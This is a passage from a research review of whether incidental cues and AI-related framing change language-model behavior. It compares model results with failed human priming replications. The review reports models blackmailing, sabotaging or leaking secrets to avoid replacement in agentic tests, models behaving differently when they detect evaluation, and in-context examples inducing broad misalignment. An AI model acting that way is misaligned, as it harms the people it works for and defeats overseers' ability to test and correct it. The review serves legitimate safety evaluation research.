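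A significant result from a model is weak evidence that people would show the same effect. GPT-4 produced significant results for 81 percent of all main effects, including 68 percent of those that were not significant in people, so its rate for the effects that were significant in people must have been about 85 percent. A positive result from GPT-4 therefore raises the odds of a significant human result by a factor of only 1.25. And if models usually respond to manipulations that had no significant effect on people, finding that they also respond to a priming cue of this kind doesn't show that they are especially susceptible to priming.

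The team excluded priming experiments, so the 68 to 83 percent range doesn't directly measure how often primes that failed in humans work on models. They also rewrote the prompts for 35 percent of the studies, often because a model had ignored an important part of the scenario. Studies with rewritten prompts didn't replicate significantly more or less often than the others. But a test of incidental cues couldn't use such rewrites, because drawing attention to a cue makes it look relevant.

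### When a model gives the same answer every time

Park's team tested text-davinci-003, a 2022 version of GPT-3.5, on 14 experiments from Many Labs 2, a project in which many laboratories repeated published findings with large samples. In six of the experiments, the model gave almost the same answer every time to a key question, so the team couldn't carry out the planned analysis. A cue could have changed the probabilities of the model's possible answers in these experiments without changing the answer it gave.

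Among the other eight, GPT-3.5 reproduced three of the original results, while people in Many Labs 2 had reproduced four. Some of GPT-3.5's effects were extreme. In Many Labs 2, people rated a gift that is expensive for its kind, such as a $45 scarf, as more generous than a costlier gift that is cheap for its kind, such as a $55 coat (d = 0.78). The model's d was 9.25. People thought a teacher was slightly more likely to call on them if they hadn't prepared for class (d = 0.18), but the model showed a much larger effect in the opposite direction (d = −2.49).

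Two of the eight experiments come close to behavioral priming, and they give a very different picture:

| Cue and outcome | Original study | Many Labs 2 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading about a natural event as structured or random, then willingness to pursue a personal goal | d = 0.49 | d = −0.02 | d = 0.06 (−0.06 to 0.19) |
| Reading about people as "consumers" or "individuals", then trust that others will save water | d = 0.87 | d = 0.12 | d = 0.11 (−0.01 to 0.23) |

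The passage about nature is a fairly pure incidental cue, because it has nothing to do with the reader's goals. It had almost no effect on the people in the replication or on the model. The word "consumers" is less incidental, since it describes the people whose behavior the reader has to predict, and it had a small effect on both. The model and people received similar materials and gave similar results in these two experiments, but the experiments tested only one old model and used a single wording each.

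Saynova's team used 14 Many Labs 2 experiments to test whether models could identify findings that don't replicate. Nine of the findings had replicated in people and five had not. The team generated 1,000 responses per experimental setup from GPT-4o and three small open models, all from 2024. They predicted that a finding would replicate if the model showed a significant effect in the original direction.

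The headline result was an F1 score of 77 percent for Mistral 7B. F1 combines precision, the share of findings predicted to replicate that did, with recall, the share of replicable findings that the model identified. Mistral's predictions covered 11 usable experiments, of which seven had replicated. Predicting that all 11 would replicate would have scored 78 percent. Mistral got eight of the 11 right, only one more than that rule would have.

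In nine of the 15 combinations of model and temperature that Saynova and colleagues tested, the model reproduced none of the effects that had failed to replicate in people. This seems to contradict Cui's study, where models produced significant results at a high rate for findings that were null in people. But Saynova and colleagues counted only effects in the original direction, and they treated uniform answers as failures to replicate. Each test also included at most five findings that had failed in people, too few to show how often models respond to cues that don't affect people.

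### Newer models miss effects that people show

More recently, in *HumanStudy-Bench*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 12 classic experiments on judgment, economic games and social behavior, all with effects that replicate well in people. They tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano. Several are smaller, cheaper members of recent model families, so the results don't show what the strongest systems do.

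Their main score estimates the probability that the human and model data support the same conclusion. In its simplest form it is

A = π_h × π_a + (1 − π_h) × (1 − π_a)

where π_h is the probability that the effect exists in people, given the human data, and π_a is the same probability for the model. Because the human effects were nearly certain, π_h was close to 1 and the score mostly reflects whether the model showed the effect too. The average was only 0.40. The best result was 0.53, from Gemini 3 Flash when the prompt gave each simulated participant an age, occupation and similar details.

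The models tended either to match a human effect closely or to miss it almost entirely. The correlation between human and model effect sizes never exceeded 0.31, so the size of an effect in people was little help in predicting its size in a model.

Researchers can't correct a model's effects simply by dividing them by two or three, as if the model were a more sensitive person, because Cui's models often responded where people had not, and Liu's often failed to respond where people reliably do. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) argue that a model's success on one set of experiments can't rule out systematic bias in a new setting, and that researchers need human data to correct the model's answers before drawing firm conclusions about people.

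Newer models also aren't more human-like on every task. *Behavioral Economics of AI* found that as models became larger or more advanced, their answers to questions about preferences became more human-like. On questions about beliefs, the advanced large models often gave rational answers instead.

### Recognizing the experiment

Participants sometimes work out what an experimenter expects and act accordingly. The cues that reveal this expectation are called demand characteristics. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) cites a 1959 report by Orne in which the effect appeared only among people who could state the hypothesis. The problem may be less serious in some human studies. According to *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), Mummolo and Peterson told people the hypothesis in a test with more than 12,000 participants, and this didn't change the treatment effects.

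A language model may have been trained on the published study and its result. *The PIMMUR Principles* reports that models recognized the experiment in about half of cases, and that newer models did so more often. Text about the walking study includes both the original claim that old-age words slow people down and the later failures to replicate it, so a model that recognized the study could produce either the original effect or the null result.

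To test how much recognition matters, Bose ran several classic experiments with both a labeled prompt, which named the effect under study, and an unlabeled one, which presented the same task as routine work. Bose also compared the textbook materials with invented ones that had the same structure. The results below are for gpt-oss-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025.

| Effect | No label, either version | Label, textbook version | Label, invented version | People |
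|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity: agreeing with a group that is obviously wrong | 0% | 83% | 39% | About 37% |
| Framing: choosing the safe option more often when the prompt describes gains instead of losses | 2 points | 62 points | 79 points | About 50 points |
| Sunk cost: continuing a bad project more often because of money already spent | 0 points | 0 points | 0 points | About 35 points |

The model showed almost no conformity or framing effect without the label naming the bias, but both effects were large when the prompt included it. Some of the conforming responses stated the correct answer before giving the group's. A researcher who tested only the labeled version would have reported strong human-like biases.

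The label may have worked as an instruction, since the word "conformity" names the kind of behavior the experiment is about. But the sunk-cost result shows that naming an effect doesn't always produce it. The framing result is also evidence against simple recall of the textbook figures, because the effect was larger with invented materials. That comparison used only one scenario of each kind, so the increase could be due to the particular scenarios.

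Llama 3.3 70B showed a clearer sign of recall. When the prompt named the conformity experiment and described the model as someone who values group harmony, the model followed the group 46 percent of the time with the textbook materials and 4 percent of the time with invented ones.

The results were different for anchoring, in which an arbitrary number influences a later estimate. Bose used an index that is 0 when the anchor has no influence and about 1 when the estimate follows it completely. People score about 0.49. For gpt-oss-120B, the index was exactly 0 on general-knowledge questions and between 0.90 and 1.01 on questions about invented quantities, and the label made little difference. So recognition can't explain every effect. But when the quantity is invented, the anchor is the only information available, and Bose points out that using it may be rational.

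Other tests found less evidence of contamination. Paraphrasing or anonymizing the experiments in *HumanStudy-Bench* changed the agreement scores by at most 5.2 percentage points, and models that recognized a study couldn't necessarily reproduce its result. Cui's team found that GPT-4 replicated 75 percent of effects from studies before 2022 and 68 percent from later ones. It replicated 74 percent of effects from open-access articles and 65 percent from paywalled ones. Exposure during training would be expected to produce differences in these directions, but neither difference was significant. GPT-4 also did no better on highly cited studies.

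### Controls for a priming experiment

None of these checks tested an incidental prime. They suggest several controls that a priming experiment could use:

| Control | If the cue itself has an effect | If recognition or demand produces the effect | Existing tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words or pictures with the same meaning | The effect remains | The effect shrinks | Bose used invented materials for other effects |
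| A disguised hypothesis, with no label and only one cue per prompt | The effect remains | The effect shrinks | Bose removed the label, and Cui's team showed one condition at a time |
| The name of a different experiment | The effect remains | Behavior moves toward the named effect | Bose proposed this but has not run it |
| A reversed prediction | The effect keeps its direction | The effect changes direction | None in these studies |

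No single control is decisive. A model could recognize the idea behind a new word list, especially when the expected result is obvious. An effect might also shrink because the new words are weaker primes. Researchers should therefore use several controls together and check that the new words are as strong as the original ones, for example by asking people to rate them.

Reversing the stated prediction could most directly separate the effect of the cue from the effect of the expectation. In Ong's game, half the prompts could state that selfish pictures increased defection in earlier research, and the other half that they reduced it. Suppose selfish pictures raise defection by 20 percentage points after the first statement and lower it by 12 after the second. The average of the two changes is +4 points, which estimates the effect of the picture. Half the difference between them is 16 points,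 which estimates the effect of the stated prediction. Doyen's team did something similar with people, giving experimenters opposite expectations about the walking study.

This test is limited because a model may treat the stated prediction as an instruction. A large response to the prediction would show that stated expectations can control the model's behavior, but not that an unstated expectation caused the original effect. An effect in the same direction under both predictions would be much stronger evidence of priming.

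If a model infers that "this is a conformity experiment," the context has had a real influence on it. But an effect that depends on this inference may never appear in normal use, because a company's ordinary emails or shopping requests seldom resemble a famous psychology study.

### How much of the contrast remains

The contrast between large effects in models and none in people depends partly on the units used. Ong's pictures have an effect of about d = 0.2 on single choices, and the failed prisoner's dilemma replication was too small to detect an effect of that size reliably.

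Random variation doesn't fully explain the human results, however, because it makes an average less certain without pulling it toward zero. If incidental cues typically affected people as much as the pictures affected Ong's models, the independent replications of behavioral priming would have had an average effect well above zero.

The remaining contrast is therefore smaller, with effects of roughly 0.1 to 0.3 in five older models and an average near zero in people. The models' effects are unlikely to come from recall of a published result, because Ong generated new pictures. Demand effects are harder to dismiss, since the expected effect of a selfish picture is easy to guess. The model tests also used only pictures and a single game, while the human studies used a wide range of tasks, from trivia tests to walking down a corridor.

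The human and model materials match most closely for the passage about a structured or random natural event, which affected neither people nor GPT-3.5. None of these experiments both gave the same incidental cue to models and a large enough group of people and found that only the models responded.

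## What AI-related framing in a prompt does

AI-related framing is wording in the context that describes AI systems, casts the model as a certain kind of AI, or describes its relation to people. Ong's pictures showed strangers unrelated to the model, but text about AI can describe the model itself. That makes it more reasonable for the model to treat the text as relevant, and harder for researchers to decide whether a change in behavior counts as priming. Signs that a scene is a test or a story work similarly, because they indicate what kind of situation the model is in.

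### Four kinds of framing

Suppose a company uses a model to manage its email. The model's context could include any of the following:

| Kind of framing | Example | Incidental or informative? |
|---|---|---|
| Text that describes AI systems | A news story about an AI that deceived its makers | Incidental, unless the task concerns the story |
| A role or name for the model | "You are Alex, an AI assistant" | The role is an instruction, and the name is incidental to the work |
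| Words about the model's relation to people | A statement that colleagues trust the assistant | Informative about the workplace, but no reason for an honest assistant to become more or less honest |
| Signs of a test or a story | A note that the prompt is part of an evaluation | Informative, because a harmful act in a test or a story may have no victim |

Whether a framing is informative depends on the behavior researchers measure. An assistant that learns its colleagues trust it has a good reason to write in a friendlier tone. But their trust should not affect whether it blackmails them, because it should never do so. A change in the rate of blackmail therefore shows a problem even when the words that caused it were relevant to the job.

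### Trust, distrust and blackmail

Hryszko (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?*, changed only the paragraph describing the model's workplace in a system prompt. The scenario came from a 2025 study by Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The model plays Alex, an AI assistant with access to a company's email. Alex finds, among routine messages, a plan to replace it with another system, a note from an employee who is uncomfortable with that plan, and evidence that the chief executive is having an affair.

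In the baseline version, the extra paragraph gave facts such as the company's founding date and number of employees. In the trust version, the model read that it had worked with the team for 18 months and that colleagues valued its judgment. In the distrust version, it read about staff doubts about AI and a coming performance review that would decide whether Alex kept its role. The goal, emails and available actions stayed the same. Each model had 200 trials per version, and another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each response included blackmail or another coercive act, such as sabotage or leaking secrets.

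| Model | Company facts | Trust | Distrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.5% | 19.0% | 37.5% |
| Grok-4 | 5.5% | 4.5% | 7.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.0% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The trust paragraph cut Gemini's rate by more than half, a drop that is very unlikely to be due to chance. The distrust paragraph didn't raise the rate. The baseline condition already included the plan to replace Gemini, so further doubts about AI may have had little effect.

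The other three models don't show whether the effect is general, because they so rarely did anything coercive. If the trust paragraph had cut Claude's odds of coercion to about a third, as it did Gemini's, Claude's rate would have fallen from 2.0 to 0.7 percent, or from four trials in 200 to one or two. That change is far too small for the experiment to detect.

The trust paragraph also told the model that it was not being tested, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of trust. According to Hryszko, Lynch's team found that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed more often when its written reasoning treated the scene as real. If Gemini responds the same way, denying that this was a test would have increased coercion and partly hidden the effect of trust. But such a denial can also raise the suspicion that the scene is a test. Repeating the experiment without that sentence would help separate the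 effect of trust from the effect of the denial.

Hryszko argues that training rewards models both for pleasing users and for suspecting them, and that reassurance reduces the suspicion. The experiment didn't vary training, so it can't test this theory. The theory's prediction that distrust would increase coercion also failed in Gemini. A simpler explanation is that blackmail is an unlikely next event in a text about a friendly office, so a model that infers what kind of text it is continuing would produce less of it. Another is that a model trying to avoid replacement could conclude that trusting colleagues would listen to an honest appeal.

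The models' reasoning changed even where their actions did not. They reasoned in a scratchpad that the prompt described as private. The share of Claude's scratchpads that mentioned leverage or bargaining fell from 80 percent at baseline to 40 percent with the trust paragraph, and the share that mentioned deception fell from 14.5 to 1 percent. GPT-4o mentioned leverage more often after the distrust paragraph (54 percent compared with 20). Some changes of this kind may only echo the prompt's wording. For example, GPT-4o wrote more about relationships after both the trust and distrust paragraphs, which each contained words about colleagues.

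In a second experiment, Hryszko tested Gemini with and without the scratchpad, in 100 trials for each condition. The trust paragraph reduced coercion from 42 to 20 percent with the scratchpad and from 42.4 to 35 percent without it. Hryszko concludes that the paragraph has its full effect only when the model reasons in writing, but the evidence is weak. The published p-value of 0.018 is for the difference between the 20 and 35 percent rates, not for the difference between the two reductions. A rough calculation from the published figures gives p = 0.12 for the latter.

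Gemini also used the scratchpad in only 27 percent of the trust trials where it was available. If the other 73 percent had gone like the trials with no scratchpad, coercion would have been about 26 percent overall, even with no coercion in the trials where Gemini wrote out its reasoning. The written reasoning may therefore not account for the whole drop to 20 percent.

Hryszko used only one wording for each version, so the result may not hold for trust in general. Changing what a model can do may also matter more than changing how people describe it. Hryszko cites a 2025 study by Gomez in which an outside channel for raising concerns reduced blackmail across ten models from 38.7 to 1.2 percent.

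### What a different name changes

In May 2026, Anthropic researchers suggested that Claude models had blackmailed people in these tests because the models treated the prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story, then acted as their earlier training text suggested an AI would (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026, *Teaching Claude Why*). News coverage made this sound more certain. Ars Technica (2026), in *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”*, quoted the company as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation."

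The technical post is more careful, and its claims have different levels of support:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaves more often when the AI in the scenario has a name other than Claude | Measured in one test, in which the model can sabotage cancer research |
| Safety training based mostly on chat left gaps when models began using tools on their own | Inferred from experiments with different training data |
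| In those gaps, the model falls back on what its earliest training led it to expect of AIs | Hypothesis |
| The model treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story | Hypothesis |
| Its expectations of AIs come from science fiction | Conjecture, which the post calls "most likely" |

The effect of the AI's name is the closest of these to a priming effect, because a randomly chosen name is no reason to sabotage research. Kutasov and colleagues found that misbehavior was significantly more common when the AI had a name they had chosen at random than when it was called Claude, although it was still quite common with Claude.

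This doesn't show that the model adopted an evil character. Anthropic trained the model to behave well as Claude, so that name may work as a reminder of the training. With a different name, the model would lose the reminder, and its behavior could get worse without any influence from fiction. To separate these explanations, researchers could compare an invented name with the names of a fictional villain and a fictional hero. If fiction influences the model, the villain's name should lead to more sabotage than the invented one, and the hero's name to less. If only the missing reminder matters, all three names should have about the same effect.

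After training on documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, models still answered differently when researchers asked what Claude thinks than when they asked what "you" think. Kutasov and colleagues found this gap even in Claude Opus 4.5. It suggests that the link between the model and its name is incomplete. The two questions mean the same thing to an ordinary user, so the difference is also a framing effect.

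In its account of the *persona selection model*, Anthropic conjectures that language models associate the role of an AI with characters such as HAL 9000 and the Terminator. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that training on text about AI changes a model's later behavior, but training changes the weights, so this result can't show what the same text would do in a prompt.

### A helpful assistant

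Other evidence suggests that describing a model's role can make very little difference. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, asked 22 versions of models from eight families to summarize documents. Each document came in two versions that were identical except for the central claim, which the model would normally accept in one and reject in the other. A faithful summary reports both claims as written. The measure was the gap between the two rates of faithful summaries:

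gap = faithful summaries of agreeable claims (%) − faithful summaries of disagreeable claims (%)

With direct prompts, the gap ranged from 3.8 percentage points to 32.3 in Claude Sonnet 4.6. A system prompt that cast the model as a helpful assistant changed the gap by 5 points or less in almost all models. DeepSeek-V3 was the main exception. When prompted to reason step by step, it faithfully summarized 71.6 percent of the disagreeable documents with the helpful-assistant prompt and 60.0 percent without it.

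Zahraei and colleagues conclude that surface framing can't switch off a tendency learned in training. Their result is good evidence that not every description of a model's role has a large effect. But most of these models had already been trained to act as helpful assistants, so the prompt may have added little new information. A hostile or unfamiliar role would be a stronger test. The task also involved summarizing other people's claims, with no threat to the model and no opportunity for blackmail.

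The models always gave their most probable output, which can hide small shifts in probability. But with 940 pairs of documents, a cue that affected many close decisions should still have changed some of them. A change of up to 5 points is small for models with a large gap, but it would exceed the smallest gap in the study.

### Signs that the scene is a test

A model that behaves better when it detects signs of testing will look safer in tests than it is in use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes a case where an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested.

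The most direct experiment is in *Value Leakage* (2026), which examines how a model's own values can bias its answers. The prompt for its task includes a note about a donation. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation, bias fell in almost all the models they tried, and the models mentioned testing more often. The sentence also said that the prompt was "designed to test your behavior", which is close to asking the model to be careful. The change may therefore reflect an implied instruction as well as a belief about being tested.

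Convincing a model that a test is real seems to be harder. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), a system prompt that described a real deployment did not convince models that they were talking to real users. With an empty system prompt, models classified the situation as a test about as often as with the deployment prompt, or more often. The style of the text could outweigh an explicit statement about whether the situation was real.

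One reason is that a model can take a sentence in the prompt as a person's claim without accepting it as true. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put false facts in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In one test, the model acted on the fact in 30 percent of its answers, but it did so without mentioning the prompt as its source in only 8 percent of answers. They then trained the model to treat such facts as its own knowledge, which raised the 8 percent rate considerably.

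Sutradhar and Roger also tried to use this training to control whether models treated Lynch's scenarios as tests. In early experiments, the training did not clearly work better than putting the same statement in an ordinary system prompt or editing the scenario. They suggest the small models were often already acting as if the scenario were true. For facts about the model's own situation, they measured only behavior, which can't show whether a model believes a statement or only acts as if it were true.

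These results complicate experiments that try to hold the model's view of the situation constant. A scene can look artificial even when the prompt describes it as real. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, separates signs of artificiality in the task, such as an unlikely request, from those in the environment, such as an unrealistic user or an implausible tool response. Changing only a statement in the system prompt leaves both kinds in place.

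Researchers have also changed models' reasoning or internal activity directly. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarizes several such studies, which had conflicting results. Schoen and colleagues changed the rate of covert actions by adding or removing thoughts about testing. Knecht and colleagues found at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models. Abdelnabi and Salem strengthened or weakened models' internal signal of being in a test, and found that the size and direction of the change in safety-related behavior varied across models. Signs of testing can therefore affect behavior a great deal, but they don't consistently improve it.

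How often a model mentions a test is also a poor measure of whether it has detected one. The same paper reports results from the AI Security Institute for two versions of Claude Opus. When the institute asked after the interaction, version 4.5 identified 12.5 percent of tests and version 4.6 identified 45.5 percent. Yet version 4.5 mentioned testing without being asked in 11.0 percent of interactions, and version 4.6 did so in 2.3 percent.

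Heidari and colleagues searched the internal activity of six open models for a pattern that separates test questions from ordinary user requests. They scored each pattern by the chance that it would rank a random user request as more like ordinary use than a random test question, so guessing would score 0.5. The best layer in every model scored above 0.7. But a judge found no sign of awareness of being tested in at least 93.9 percent of the models' responses to test questions, and the internal score did little to predict which responses showed such signs.

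The internal pattern may partly reflect subject matter or style, because the ordinary requests came from real conversations and the test questions came from standard benchmarks. Artificially adding the pattern to some models' activity made them talk more about being tested, which is better evidence that the pattern is related to testing. This doesn't show that the pattern changes harmful behavior, because the experiment measured only what the models said about tests.

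### Bad advice as an example or as a document

Of the four kinds of framing, the news story about a deceptive AI is the most purely incidental cue, and there is the least direct evidence about its effect. The closest experiment uses harmful text on other subjects to study emergent misalignment, in which narrow bad examples lead to broad bad behavior. Researchers first found this in models trained on such examples. Afonin and colleagues later found that examples in the prompt could also produce it, with no change to the weights. They explained it as a conflict between safety and following the context, because telling the model to prioritize the context made the effect stronger.

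Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, point out that such prompts both expose the model to harmful text and present that text as a series of answers for the model to continue. To separate the two, they put the same harmful answers in two formats. One used continuation framing, which presents the answers as behavior for the model to continue, and the other presented them as documents to consult.

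The harmful answers gave reckless financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. For each subject, the team drew ten sets of eight answers and tested each set with 64 questions, many on unrelated subjects. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored the responses from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. A response counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, so nonsense did not count.

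In Gemini 3.1 Pro, misalignment was 30.0 percentage points higher with examples than with documents for the financial advice, and 31.6 points higher for the sports advice. With documents, it stayed below 1 percent. The difference appeared in all ten sets for each subject and ranged from 11 to 44 points. It also remained after the team removed every question close to finance, physical risk, medicine, illegality or a vulnerable person. On the remaining 35 questions, the rates for finance were 28.6 percent with examples and 1.1 percent with documents, and those for sports were 31.4 and 1.4 percent.

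Human raters who did not know which format had produced each response found a similar difference. For the sports advice, they judged 26.3 percent of the sampled responses misaligned after examples and 1.3 percent after documents.

The team then changed one feature at a time, using the same harmful financial answers:

| Presentation of the harmful answers | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|
| Documents, with no request to continue them | 0% |
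| A log of an assistant's answers, with no request to continue it | 3.9% |
| The same log, with a request to continue in the same way | 52.3% |
| Documents, with a request to continue in the same way | 68.0% |

A question-and-answer layout had no effect when a label described the answers as bad examples or as someone else's case. The request to continue produced no misaligned responses when the documents contained safe advice of the same length, compared with 54.3 percent for harmful advice on either subject. Gemini therefore became broadly misaligned only when the context contained harmful behavior and prompted the model to continue it.

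This makes the main effect closer to following an instruction than to priming. A model asked to continue harmful behavior can produce more of it by following the request, even if a safe model should refuse. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction following could explain the pattern. The documents without a request are the better test of an incidental cue, and they had almost no effect on unrelated questions.

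The effect of continuation also varied greatly between models. Grok 4.1 showed differences of 10.9 points for the financial advice and 12.5 points for examples of false beliefs, both smaller than Gemini's. Kimi K2.5 showed a weaker effect, and only for false beliefs. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no difference between the two formats. Smaller Qwen and Mistral models showed no consistent difference, even with 128 examples, because most refused or became incoherent.

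The apparent source of the harmful text affected Grok's misalignment but not Gemini's. When the prompt included an instruction to continue the same behavior, Gemini's misalignment rose by about 45 points whether the text appeared as its own earlier answers or as tool output. Grok's reached 35.2 percent for finance and 19.0 percent for sports when the text appeared as its own answers, but stayed below 2 percent when it appeared as tool output.

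A system message could remove the effect in Gemini. When the team put requests to continue harmful advice inside a user's message, 40 to 56 percent of responses were misaligned. None of the 105 responses in any of the four conditions was misaligned when a system message described that material as untrusted evidence. The team did not test attacks designed to get around the system message, so the result doesn't show that it would stop a determined attacker.

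None of this text was about AI. The results suggest but don't show that a news story about a rogue AI would have little effect as a document, and that a transcript of a rogue AI's behavior could have more effect if the prompt presented it as the model's own earlier behavior. But a story about a rogue AI, unlike a document with bad investment advice, describes something of the same kind as the model, so it could influence the model's idea of its own role even if the prompt doesn't invite the model to continue it. Testing this would require presenting the same passages about a rogue AI both as documents and as the model's own earlier behavior, along with matched passages about a well-behaved AI.

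### A test of story framing

An online post, *Misgeneralization of Fictional Training Data as a Contributor to Misalignment*, proposes a more direct test of the idea that models act out stories. The model would read about an AI that is about to lose its place to a newer system with different values. Researchers would describe the events in either dramatic or ordinary language, and ask for either a science fiction story or a realistic prediction:

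| | Dramatic language | Ordinary language |
|---|---|---|
| Write a science fiction story | Story language and story task | Ordinary language and story task |
| Predict what will really happen | Story language and realistic task | Ordinary language and realistic task |

They would then count how often the AI in the model's answer misbehaves, for example by sabotaging its replacement or copying itself elsewhere. More misbehavior in the story task would show only that the model can reproduce the conventions of science fiction. The important comparison is in the bottom row. If dramatic language increased misbehavior even in realistic predictions, the prompt's style would have influenced the answer without an instruction to write fiction.

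No one appears to have published a study using this full design. Hryszko varied how colleagues treated the AI, and Liu's team varied whether harmful text was presented as something to continue, but neither crossed dramatic language with a realistic task.

As the post acknowledges, even a positive result would not show that the model itself would misbehave, because a model can predict that an AI in a scenario will misbehave without doing so itself. A stronger test would have the model manage the email and choose its own actions. It would also need to keep the facts the same across framings, because dramatic descriptions tend to make threats sound more serious, and a more serious threat is a reason to act differently.

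Experiments should also test dramatic language in a scene with no threat from an AI, such as a tense business negotiation. If that increased misbehavior equally, drama in general would explain the effect, without any need to invoke stories about rogue AIs.

Finding a suitable scenario would be difficult with current models. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the published blackmail scenario and a related espionage scenario 48 times across several models, and none took the harmful action. The true rate could still be as high as about 6 percent, but an effect of framing would be very hard to detect at rates this low.

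If dramatic language raised misbehavior from 20 to 30 percent, researchers would need about 290 runs of each version of the prompt to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a rise from 1 to 2 percent with the same chance would take about 2,300 runs per version. Researchers would also need to test several wordings of each version.

Another weakness of the familiar scenarios is that Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on similar situations. Kutasov and colleagues found that this kind of training could lower the rate of bad behavior in the tests without improving behavior as much elsewhere. A null result from a well-known blackmail story could therefore mean that the model has learned how to behave in that story. A new scenario with a different temptation and kind of workplace would better test whether dramatic language still changes what the model does.

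## What human exposure research can tell us about models

We assume that models respond to exposure as people do if we conclude, from the failure of behavioral priming in people, that talk about AI in a prompt is harmless. We make the same assumption if we conclude from Ong's results that models are as suggestible as psychologists once thought people were. A similar assumption lies behind the claim that text which changes a model's behavior in a prompt would also change it in training.

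### From people to models and back

The reassuring argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Incidental exposure does not change people's behavior.
2. Models respond to exposure as people do.
3. Therefore, talk about AI in a prompt will not change a model's behavior.

Replications of behavioral priming studies show that brief cues don't reliably change people's later, unrelated behavior, but a word such as "gamble" can affect an immediate choice, and exposure can affect what people believe. In the illusory truth effect, people rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before. *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2023) confirmed this effect with 1,000 people in the UK. Participants rated statements such as "The Slateford Aqueduct has 100 arches" on qualities such as how interesting they were, and later rated them for truth. Earlier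 exposure raised truth ratings near the middle of the six-point scale by about 0.26 points.

The conclusion also goes further than the premises allow, because much of what prompts say about AI isn't incidental. A description of the model's role, for example, gives it information it can act on. Researchers can also test the conclusion directly on models. When Hryszko did so, a paragraph about trust more than halved Gemini's rate of coercion.

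The opposite argument starts from models:

1. Incidental cues change models' choices.
2. If incidental cues change models' choices, then models respond to exposure as people do.
3. Therefore, findings about human exposure apply to models.

Incidental cues do change some models' choices, but the human evidence contradicts the second premise. Independent teams found that such cues usually don't change what people do, so a model that responds to them is unlike people in that respect. The conclusion is also too vague to be useful, because the human literature contains both large original effects and failed replications. Someone predicting how a news story will affect a model could use the original studies to predict a large effect or the replications to predict little or none.

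### What the analogy needs

Either argument could still work if people and models were alike in the ways that determine whether exposure has an effect.

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | The cue must leave a trace in memory that later affects a judgment or movement | The cue is still in the context, and the response is more text |
| Duration | Usually under a second for words that people don't notice, but up to weeks for illusory truth | As long as the cue stays in the context, though its effect may weaken with distance |
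| Discounting a source | Depends on how credible the source seems | Varies greatly between models |
| Competing influences | Everything else the person perceives, wants and remembers | The rest of the context and the effects of training |

Griffin's team had to work around this difference in duration because their model, the 2022 version of GPT-3.5, had no memory between prompts. Rating a statement in one prompt couldn't affect the model's answer in the next, so the team started the second prompt with a list of the earlier statements and ratings. This gave the model a copy of the statements, which the human participants had to remember.

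An alarming article about AI can stay in a model's context word for word throughout a long task, whereas a person who has read it has only a memory of it.

People can also dismiss a claim because they distrust its source. To test whether models do the same, *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) added wrong answers to multiple-choice prompts and stated how often their source was right. The table shows how often each model deferred to the wrong answer.

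| Model | Source described as right 20% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Gemma's response depended heavily on the source's stated reliability, while Qwen deferred about as often to a source that was usually wrong as to one that was usually right. Gemma's high figure isn't necessarily a fault, since a source that is right 90 percent of the time is often worth following.

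How a source is labeled also affects models. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, found that four models conformed more to answers labeled as coming from human experts than to answers from other language models, even when the experts were wrong. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that false claims were especially influential when they appeared as the official output of a lookup tool. However, *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that models' use of sources differed both from human patterns and from the preferences the models stated when asked. We therefore can't infer how a particular model will treat a tabloid story from how people discount it.

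Short experiments also may not show how models behave in ordinary use, because thousands of tokens of office work could outweigh a cue that affects a model's response to a short prompt.

### When a model shows a discredited effect

People and models may give the same answer for different reasons. In *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?*, Suri, Slater and colleagues (2023) described a collector who found a rare coin two years ago, has just found an identical one, and must give one of them to a museum. Of 40 people, 34 chose to keep the older coin, as did ChatGPT in 37 of 40 trials. Most of the people mentioned feelings such as attachment or nostalgia, and ChatGPT's most common reason was sentimental value. People know what it is like to grow attached to a possession, but ChatGPT, which has never owned a coin, could give the same answer just by having learned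 what collectors say.

Griffin and colleagues list four kinds of explanation for such effects in models, which can overlap:

| Explanation | How it could produce illusory truth in a model | What researchers would need to study |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Repetition changes the model's internal activity in a way that favors the label "true" | The network |
| Meaning | People often use "true" for statements they have heard before, so this is part of what the word means | The model's use of the word |
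| Parrot | The training text contains traces of people believing repeated statements | The training text |
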